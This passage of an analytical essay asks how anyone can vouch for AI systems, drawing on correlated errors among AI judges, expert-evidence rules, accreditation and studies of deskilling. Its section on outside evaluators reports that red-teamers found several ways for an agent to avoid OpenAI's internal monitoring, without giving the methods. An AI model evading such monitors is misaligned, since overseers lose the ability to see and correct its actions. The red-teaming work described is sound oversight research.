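At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and correct on 290 of those, or 91%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been correct on nearly all of them. Differences in difficulty between items explained little of the shortfall, and Dawid and Skene's method did little to reduce it.

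Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one for each item, so a model counted as wrong when it disagreed with that majority. If the models sometimes understood a sentence better than most people did, they would have appeared to share a mistake. This probably accounts for some of the apparent shared errors on ambiguous sentences, but it can't explain shared errors on questions with clear answers.

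A group of judges may still be useful even if it amounts to only a few independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of models and instructions amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's group did no better than its best member on most tasks, but a hospital might reasonably prefer the group anyway, since nobody knows beforehand which member is best.

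Comparing judges two at a time can also hide how often they are all wrong together. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, each get two of four images wrong. A is wrong about images 1 and 2, and B about images 1 and 3. If C is wrong about images 1 and 4, every pair shares exactly one mistake, and all three are wrong about image 1. If C is wrong about images 2 and 3 instead, every pair still shares exactly one mistake, but the three are never all wrong about the same image.

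Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on pairs of models had predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these apparent failures could be errors in the answer key. But if the key is right, no vote among the 67 models could have produced the right answers to those problems.

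### Looking for contradictions

Without an answer key, it is easier to prove that judges share a mistake than to prove that they don't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same falsehood, and we can know this without knowing which number is larger.

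The test misses models that are consistently wrong. Suppose two models are given 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim. They both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test reveals those 6, but the other 4 look like agreement on the truth. In the models' written answers, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. A low count of detected errors is therefore weak evidence that two models are reliable, particularly if their makers have trained them to avoid contradicting themselves.

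Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to choose models from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families reduced the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two judges can accept the same falsehood because their errors are correlated or because each is often wrong, and a more diverse pair may contain a worse judge.

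### Choosing experts by one's own judgement

How someone chooses the judges can also create shared mistakes. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks how people can find experts in a field where only an expert can recognise one. Non-experts can test a mechanic's skill by checking whether their car works. They can rarely judge a particle physicist directly, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers depend on particle physics. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if non-experts have no such test for it and it has no link to a field they can test. He suggests morality and art as likely examples.

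On an island, people have to assess experts with their own abilities in that field. Nguyen argues that they can still recognise someone better than themselves, and need not count every disagreement as the other person's mistake. An adviser may keep offering arguments that they come to find better than their own, or a friend may point out details in a painting that they had missed and can then see. The newcomer might likewise win over the department by showing its members what to look for in the faint images.

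But people also use their own abilities to decide whether an argument or a detail is any good. If those abilities are badly flawed, people will choose bad advisers, whose agreement will make them more confident. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. It can develop without anyone being lazy or dishonest, when people rely on experts to check their beliefs, use those same beliefs to choose the experts, and have no independent way to discover a failure.

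Suppose the radiologist wants three colleagues to help her assess the system, and tests ten candidates on the 400 archive images. Five miss the same 20 faint cancers as she does, and the other five read every image correctly. The first five agree with her about all 400 images and the others about only 380, so she chooses three of the first five. These three agree with one another about every image, so Dawid and Skene's method would rate them all as perfect, although each is right about only 95% of the images. By choosing the colleagues who agreed with her most, she has removed the independence that the method requires.

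AI judges can produce a similar result. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers served as the ground truth, scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy, though they didn't establish that the similarity caused the higher scores. Still, a hospital that let its current AI system help choose the next one would have reason to worry.

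Reading mammograms isn't a cognitive island, because a patient whose cancer was missed may come back with a lump. Judging AI systems isn't one either, but the tests are slow and hard for outsiders to interpret. Nguyen calls such a field a "cognitive swamp" and thinks it can work much like an island for a time, which is when the hospital wants the signature.

### What agreement adds to the radiologist's case

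Suppose the radiologist and the system each label 90 of 100 images correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81 images and both wrong on 1, so a label they agree on is right 99% of the time. If they share half their mistakes, they will both be right on 85 and both wrong on 5, and a label they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they share all their mistakes, a label they agree on is right 90% of the time, the same as a label from either one alone.

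She can therefore use agreement as evidence only if she can defend a claim about how often the judges make the same mistakes. Other people may find that claim easier to investigate than her ability to recognise a good system. A review panel can ask where the human judges trained and whose labels the AI systems learned from. Since judges with different backgrounds can still make the same mistakes, she also needs to compare their errors on images whose correct answers she knows from biopsies or follow-up.

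She should first check the images on which the judges disagree, but she should also check some on which they all agree. If she picked 100 of the 400 archive images at random, she would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 20 faint cancers, and the patient's later records could expose the mistake. Finding no mistakes in such a sample would be reassuring but not conclusive. In a large archive, even if all 100 sampled labels were correct, the judges could still share mistakes on up to about 3% of the images, and only about 1% of screened women have cancer.

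## How courts, accreditors and conferences decide who may vouch

Courts, accreditation bodies and scientific conferences have to decide who is fit to vouch, often without having the skill in question themselves. A judge deciding whether a jury may hear a medical expert, for example, can't wait two years to see whether the expert correctly predicted which patients would fall ill. Each institution therefore relies on somebody, who in turn relies on somebody else. Some of these chains end in a test that whoever is vouching could have failed, and others end in people or organisations that approve one another.

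### Expert witnesses in American courts

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. A witness can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls the witness must also persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- the testimony will help the jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
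- the expert has applied those principles and methods reliably to the case

Until 1993, most federal courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision, and asked whether experts in the relevant field generally accepted a method. That test let a profession vouch for its own methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made general acceptance one factor among several. Judges may now also ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

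The Supreme Court later added that a judge need not admit an opinion if only "the ipse dixit of the expert" connects it to the data. "Ipse dixit" is Latin for "he himself said it". The Court's reasoning is close to Reid's point about asking a man whether he is honest.

Judges have applied these standards to experts who rely on AI. A memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes two examples. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, an expert used two commercial tools to help value eight patents. The court excluded his testimony, partly because he could not explain how one of the tools calculated its scores. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state case, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court entered the same prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each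 time. When the court asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, the response was that experts should verify them.

At most one of Copilot's differing figures could be right, and nobody had offered any other evidence that Copilot was reliable. The court therefore did not have to decide how far to believe a machine about its own reliability.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI system. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), it is less clear what happens when a party offers the output alone, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. Output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements.

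Suppose a woman sues the hospital over a missed cancer, and the hospital offers the system's label as evidence that her image looked clear. Under Rule 707, the hospital would have to show the judge that the system was reliable before a technician could give the jury a printout of the label.

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" covered far more than machine learning, even though the draft exempted simple scientific instruments. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because judges can already handle complicated computer analysis under the existing rules. A submission to a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that judges should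 not have to translate rules written for human experts into rules for machines.

The Washington Legal Foundation opposed the rule, arguing in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that it would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded to the related worry that parties would stop calling experts. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth pointed out that "the status quo already allows this". Roth seems right about admissibility, since a rule that adds a condition can hardly make evidence offered without an expert easier to admit. But a party might be more willing to do without an expert once a rule described how.

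Grimm and Grossman (2026), two specialists in electronic evidence, supported the proposal because they thought it would help courts with problems the current rules handle poorly. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it to stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards for human experts (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) considers experts vital but objects that no single person knows everything needed to show that an AI system works. A data scientist may have to describe the training data, and a developer may have to explain the design. If five people each vouched for one part of a system, and each was right 95% of the time independently of the others, all five would be right only about 77% of the time. A test of the whole system avoids this problem because it checks all the parts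 together, but someone must still judge whether the test resembles the case in court.

### A human expert or a good test?

Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit an AI system's output without an expert to explain it. Some wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased tests could be enough. Sparrow and Flenady have much the same disagreement with computational reliabilists.

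The committee's compromise redraft of May 2026 covers evidence from "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, and requires a party to warn the other side before using it. An expert must "ordinarily" explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The draft note gives as an example convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

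Under the note, courts should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but a party can overcome the problem if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and validation studies show that it seldom errs. The memorandum quotes a similar argument from an article by Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, who borrow a question from the AI textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Would you rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation?

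Most people would probably choose the second aircraft, although one that crashed on 3% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 safely. Airline passengers rely on much longer records, and on engineers who can explain why the next flight should go like the earlier ones. The draft note includes similar questions about whether the training data represent the people in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. For the woman suing the hospital, a record from another make of scanner might not be enough.

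Under the redraft, an expert would ordinarily have to satisfy the judge before trial, but the party could then show the output to the jury without calling the expert. Jurors would see the label without hearing anyone cross-examined about it. The committee recognises the problem and suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable, but a warning is a poor substitute for cross-examining a witness.

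On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment, and to have technology experts examine it in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), this meant no version could take effect for more than three years. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also took no action in June.

The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether courts needed the two draft rules, Rule 707 and one on deepfakes. Later that autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. For now, federal judges have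 only the existing rules. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

At present, a video can usually go before a jury if a witness recognises the people in it. Draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, would change this where the other side produced real evidence that AI had fabricated the video. The judge would then have to find that the video was more likely than not authentic before admitting it. The witness's word would not ordinarily be enough, because someone who knows the people well may still mistake a good fake for a real video.

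*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the October meeting that she didn't expect any scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. If she is right, judges will have to rely on where a file came from and who has handled it. But the committee has been reluctant to act because the problem still seems rare. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge.

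In each of these disputes, the judge makes the final decision at trial, subject to appeal. Judges don't get their authority from the experts they assess, so their authority isn't circular. But a judge who can't assess a method may rely on what the experts think of one another.

### Bite marks

Forensic dentists have testified that a mark on a victim's skin came from a particular suspect's teeth. A California appeals court allowed such testimony in 1975, in *People v. Marx*, while conceding there was no established science of identifying people this way. Other courts cited the decision. In 1976 a group of dentists founded the American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies specialists. Judges could then point to earlier rulings and to witnesses' certificates, though neither showed how often the dentists were right.

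In 1992 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after a dentist testified that his teeth matched a bite mark on the victim. DNA evidence cleared him ten years later.

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (National Academy of Sciences, 2009) found no scientific basis for using a bite mark to identify one person to the exclusion of everyone else. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wanted methods based on examiners' judgement to be validated by studies in which examiners assess many samples for which the researchers know the correct answers. The few relevant studies of bite marks showed high error rates, and the council concluded that the method was far from meeting this standard. It added that experience, certification and accreditation were no substitute for such evidence.

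The council also described a study by the dentists' own board. Thirty-eight certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and said whether there was enough evidence to decide if each was a human bite. They were unanimous about only 4.

That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because 38 people rarely all agree. If each examiner had independently given the usual answer 92% of the time, they would still have been unanimous about only 4 photographs. But at least 90% of them would have agreed about roughly 64, whereas in the study they did so for only 20. Nobody compared the answers with known facts, so the study didn't measure accuracy. Still, examiners who disagree this often about whether they have enough evidence can't all be judging it correctly.

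Sparrow and Flenady use the common law as a model of how a community can correct its mistakes. The bite-mark rulings suggest that precedent can also preserve a mistake for decades, as each court relies on the one before. Much of the correction came from DNA laboratories and panels of scientists rather than the courts, and some courts kept admitting bite-mark evidence after 2009.

The scientists on these panels had less need for someone to vouch for them than the dentists did, because the 2016 council asked for a test whose result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the council. Dentists who disagreed could have proved the council wrong by taking the test and doing well.

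### Who accredits the accreditors?

Suppose the mammogram system's manufacturer shows the hospital a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. A company called a certification body issued it after auditing the manufacturer. To show that its certificates can be trusted, the certification body cites its own accreditation, which a national accreditation body granted after reviewing its procedures and watching some of its auditors at work.

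Accreditation bodies check one another through regional and international associations. Members send teams to evaluate other members, and those that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. This process, called peer evaluation, is a formal version of what Brandom calls reciprocal recognition.

The evaluators need not be lenient, since they follow a published standard, they come from other countries, and their association can suspend a member. European law also requires each government to monitor its national accreditation body. But the evaluators mainly check whether a body works competently and in the prescribed way. If every member accepted a style of audit that failed to detect bad AI systems, they could evaluate one another thoroughly without discovering the flaw.

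Accreditation of testing laboratories comes closer to checking results. Organisers of proficiency tests send the same sample to many laboratories and compare their answers. In some tests, the organisers know what the sample contains because they prepared it. In others, they take the laboratories' consensus as the correct value, so a mistake that most of the laboratories share would count as the right answer.

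ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It should make those audits more reliable, but it doesn't change how the chain of accreditation ends. A certificate for a management system also doesn't establish that any particular product is accurate. For example, a manufacturer could deserve a certificate for the way it investigates missed cancers and still sell a system that misses many.

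The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies partly on notified bodies, organisations that a member state has approved to assess products. A national authority decides whether they are competent, but the state may leave the assessment to its accreditation body. If it does, this chain also depends on peer evaluation, although the state remains responsible and the European Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, the provider assesses its own compliance without a notified body. At first, then, only the company that wants to sell the product vouches for it, though authorities can inspect it later.

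The mammogram system would normally also need approval under the EU's separate rules for medical devices. A notified body reviews the manufacturer's clinical evidence, which may include cancers confirmed by biopsy. Of these documents, that evidence would probably be the most useful to the hospital in judging whether the system finds cancer, though the manufacturer will have chosen where to collect it.

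### Authors who may not understand their papers

Scientific conferences usually rely on peer review, in which researchers in a field judge each other's work. In theoretical computer science, a reviewer can also check whether a proof is correct. Conferences have traditionally been able to assume that someone who submitted a long, correct proof understood it.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assume that authors understand the papers they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the conference makes all submissions public with the authors'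 names on them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The video mainly tests whether a person can give reasons for the result, which is what Sparrow and Flenady ask of someone who vouches for a machine. A proof in Lean would be better evidence than any explanation that the theorem is true. A recording is a limited test, since an author could memorise a script written by an AI system, and nobody can interrupt a video with a question. Public submissions may help a little, because authors who put their names to work they don't understand risk embarrassment in front of the whole field.

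Submissions have roughly doubled despite these rules. The two previous conferences each drew about 800, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026, so reviewers will probably have less time to find out what each author understands.

Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theoretical computer science faculty for hiring committees to question candidates in person. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Preparing for an hour of unexpected questions is much harder than preparing a video. The questioners still have to recognise a good answer, but they can compare the candidate's answers with a proof that others have checked.

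### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

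OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms affect how much a favourable report is worth. If a company could block reports it disliked, readers would see only the favourable ones and wouldn't know how many it had blocked. Giving up the veto removes that problem. Redactions and delays are easier to justify, because a report might reveal a security weakness before anyone has fixed it. However, readers can't tell what a redacted passage contained.

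Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator the bank can't replace, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Companies that choose their own evaluators may prefer ones who share their views, as the radiologist did when she chose colleagues who agreed with her. No accreditation body decides who is fit to evaluate an AI company, so an evaluator's standing depends mostly on its reputation among researchers and on companies' willingness to let it in.

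But evaluators can earn that reputation by finding faults that others can confirm. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

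Nobody had to trust METR's general judgement to accept these findings, because OpenAI could check each one. If METR had found nothing wrong, readers would have had to rely much more on the evaluators' skill, trusting that they were capable of finding a fault and had looked in the right places.

### Where the chains end

These institutions differ in who has the last word and in what could show that they had approved the wrong person:

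| Who vouches | Who has the last word | What could expose a bad voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Expert witness | A judge, subject to appeal | Known error rates, if the judge asks for them |
| Bite-mark examiner before 2009 | A judge, relying on precedent and on other examiners | DNA evidence, years later and in a few cases |
| Certifier of AI management | Accreditation bodies that evaluate one another | Failures by certified companies, if anyone traces them to the audit |
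| Author of a STOC paper | Other researchers | An error in the proof, or a poor explanation |
| Evaluator inside an AI company | The company that grants access, and public opinion | A serious fault that the evaluator missed |

Only the certifiers' chain formally ends in mutual recognition, but bite-mark examiners came close to it in practice. A test result can be used in any of these chains if somebody collects it and sends it to the people who decide who may vouch. DNA laboratories exposed wrongful convictions because they were testing the evidence for other reasons. If an AI system sold by a certified company begins to miss cancers, the hospital will probably complain to the company, and the accreditation body may never hear of it.

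For radiologists in the United States, this reporting is partly compulsory. Regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require each clinic to follow up the mammograms its radiologists found suspicious, compare their readings with biopsy results and review each radiologist's figures at least once a year. The clinic must also investigate any missed cancers it learns about. So if the radiologist works in the United States, her standing as a reader of mammograms depends on her record as well as her colleagues' opinion of her. The regulations don't require a similar record of the AI systems she has approved.

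## Does using the machine change the judgement of the person who vouches?

If a radiologist reads every mammogram with an AI system's help, her yearly figures measure only their combined performance, so her own skill could decline without anyone noticing. When the hospital asks her to renew her signature, she will judge the system with whatever skill and standards she has after a year of using it.

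### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI support, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

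The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for the margin of error, this six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

These doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They also cite a mammography experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support.

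The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. The centres carried out almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, after Poland suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but the new patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as it would if they had just had an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

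If the fall was real, it would also mislead anyone assessing the AI. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI appears to help. But the same centres had found them in 28.4% before they had AI. Chance could explain either difference, but a voucher who looked only at the second period would miss the higher figure.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Given the margin of error, their true rate could have fallen to about 23%. The seven less experienced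 doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but this was no better than their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which the Polish doctors may have been missing. A radiologist renewing her signature is in the same position as the Polish doctors because she is still using the system.

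Other evidence is also mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal", because doctors' unaided detection rates held up over three years of AI use. Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve or decline over such a long period for other reasons. MIT Media Lab describes a four-week study of people judging whether news was real. By the end, they were worse at this without AI than at the start, mainly because they missed more fake stories. A radiologist who changed in the same way would still clear healthy women correctly but miss more cancers.

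*Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a theoretical review which concludes that relying on AI can erode specific learned skills, while basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. If so, the radiologist's ability to read mammograms is more at risk than the general good sense she uses to decide whether a test sample is representative.

### Judging one's own performance

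A radiologist could allow for a decline in her skill if she knew about it, but people who use AI often misjudge how well they are doing.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right, about three more than people who worked alone in an earlier study, but thought they had got 16.5 right. Those who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their own scores.

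The participants also expected ChatGPT to get about 16.5 right by itself. They may have been estimating how good the machine was rather than how well they had used it, though the averages could also match by coincidence.

The first experiment had no unaided group of its own. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second one, in which researchers split 452 people into a group with AI and a group without, and offered a bonus to anyone who estimated their own score correctly. The AI group again scored higher and overestimated its scores. In the unaided group the weakest performers overestimated most, as psychologists have often found, but with AI the error was much the same for everyone. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that its best radiologists would be the best judges of their own AI-assisted work.

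The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which AI tools reduced people's overconfidence but sometimes made their self-assessments less precise.

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, the evaluator mentioned earlier. Sixteen software developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

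The slowdown finding itself is out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers were about 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones were about 4% faster, though both margins of error included no change (METR, 2026). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers who most valued AI declined to take part or held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it.

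Even with better tools, people's own estimates of how much AI helps them remain doubtful. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median worker claimed to be working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people gave estimates of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which covers three experiments with 2,691 people, also found that people expected AI to save more time and effort on simple tasks than it did, and that AI was used more often than people had predicted.

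The radiologist's impression that the system has made her faster or more accurate is therefore weak evidence that it has. The developers had worked on their own projects and knew how long each task had taken, but they were still wrong about the overall effect.

### Standards that change during grading

Someone can also change their mind about what counts as a good answer. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners tested a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model's task was to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their marks. As they went along, the practitioners added criteria and reinterpreted existing ones, which the researchers called "criteria drift". Several wanted to change their earlier marks.

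This creates a circle, because people need criteria to grade the outputs but work out some of the criteria by grading. The circle may be harmless. One practitioner said grading had revealed rules that weren't in the original instructions, and another thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. The study had nine volunteers and no comparison group, so we can't know from it how often the changes to the criteria were improvements.

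*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) separated the two stages. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria after reading only the instructions to the AI. They then saw three outputs and were asked to refine or add to their criteria. The experts put much of their specialised knowledge into the first stage, when dietitians, for instance, set minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar. Because the request to revise could itself have prompted changes, measuring the effect of the outputs would have required another group that revised its criteria without seeing any.

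People also give inconsistent grades when their standards haven't moved in any particular direction. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), an annotator unknowingly rated some items twice and gave the same rating only 54.2% of the time, though 86.1% of the repeats were within one point. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used the same method with two people labelling uses of a figure of speech in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. One person kept their original label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats and the other on 67, and their few changes to and from "annoying" showed no significant drift. However, one of them used that label more often in a second batch on a different day.

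If the radiologist regrades 80 of the system's outputs and changes her mind about 15, that alone wouldn't suggest that the system had influenced her. It would be more worrying if 14 of the 15 changes favoured the system.

### Learning from the system or giving way to it

It is not wrong in itself to be influenced by a machine. Radiologists learn from teachers and colleagues, and a system can point out a real mistake. When GPT-6 Astra's answers revealed the physicists' errors, the physicists could confirm each one by redoing the calculation.

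Suppose the radiologist used to miss the 20 faint cancers among the 400 archive images, and the system marks them. She learns to recognise them, and biopsies confirm that they are cancers. Her agreement with the system rises from 95% to 100%, and so does her accuracy. Now suppose instead that she used to read all 400 images correctly and the system misses the 20. After a year of using it, she misses them too. Her agreement with the system again rises from 95% to 100%, but her accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. In both cases she might say that she had learned from the system, and only the biopsies would show whether she was right.

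A rise in her accuracy still wouldn't prove that she can judge the system. Suppose two radiologists each disagree with it at first about 200 images, and it turns out to be right about 150 of them. Each then sees its label and may change her mind:

| | Changes her mind when the system is right | Changes her mind when the system is wrong | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah | 120 of 150 | 5 of 50 | 165 of 200 |
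| Dr Berg | 120 of 150 | 40 of 50 | 130 of 200 |

Both began with 50 correct answers, so the system has helped both of them. But Dr Berg changes her mind 80% of the time whether the system is right or wrong, so her change of mind has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the system's label is correct. She would have got 150 right by always accepting the system's label. Dr Shah is eight times as likely to accept a correct label as an incorrect one, so her acceptance gives the hospital some evidence that the label is correct.

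People who learn from a system may also use it differently from people who merely rely on it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the larger of their two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This second comparison may partly reflect differences between the people, since they chose how to use the AI, but it fits the idea that someone who works through a correction learns more than someone who just accepts it.

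Even real learning can make the radiologist less useful as a check on the system. Suppose the system is wrong about 20 of the 400 images and she is wrong about 40, including 2 of the same ones. Comparing their labels would reveal 18 of the system's mistakes. A year later she is wrong about only 25, but the system is also wrong about 12 of these, so the comparison would now reveal only 8 of its mistakes.

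A biopsy can't settle whether a change in her standards was an improvement. Suppose she decides beforehand that a system must find 90% of cancers, but when this one finds 85%, she concludes that some of those it missed were too small to count. She may be right, since screening can find growths that would never have harmed anyone. But she should be willing to apply the new standard to a rival system, and to defend it to someone who doesn't know which system benefits from it. If she has reason to suspect that the system has swayed her, she is no longer in the situation Bergmann calls benign, and she can't remove the suspicion by consulting the same judgement.

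### Keeping an independent check

As a precaution, the radiologist can record her own verdict on each image before she sees the system's. Once the biopsies and follow-up are in, the hospital could see whether she changes her mind more like Dr Shah or Dr Berg. Recording her verdict first keeps the system's marks on that image from affecting it, but the marks she saw last year still can. The mammography experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite suggests that she may also look less carefully if she knows the system's opinion is coming.

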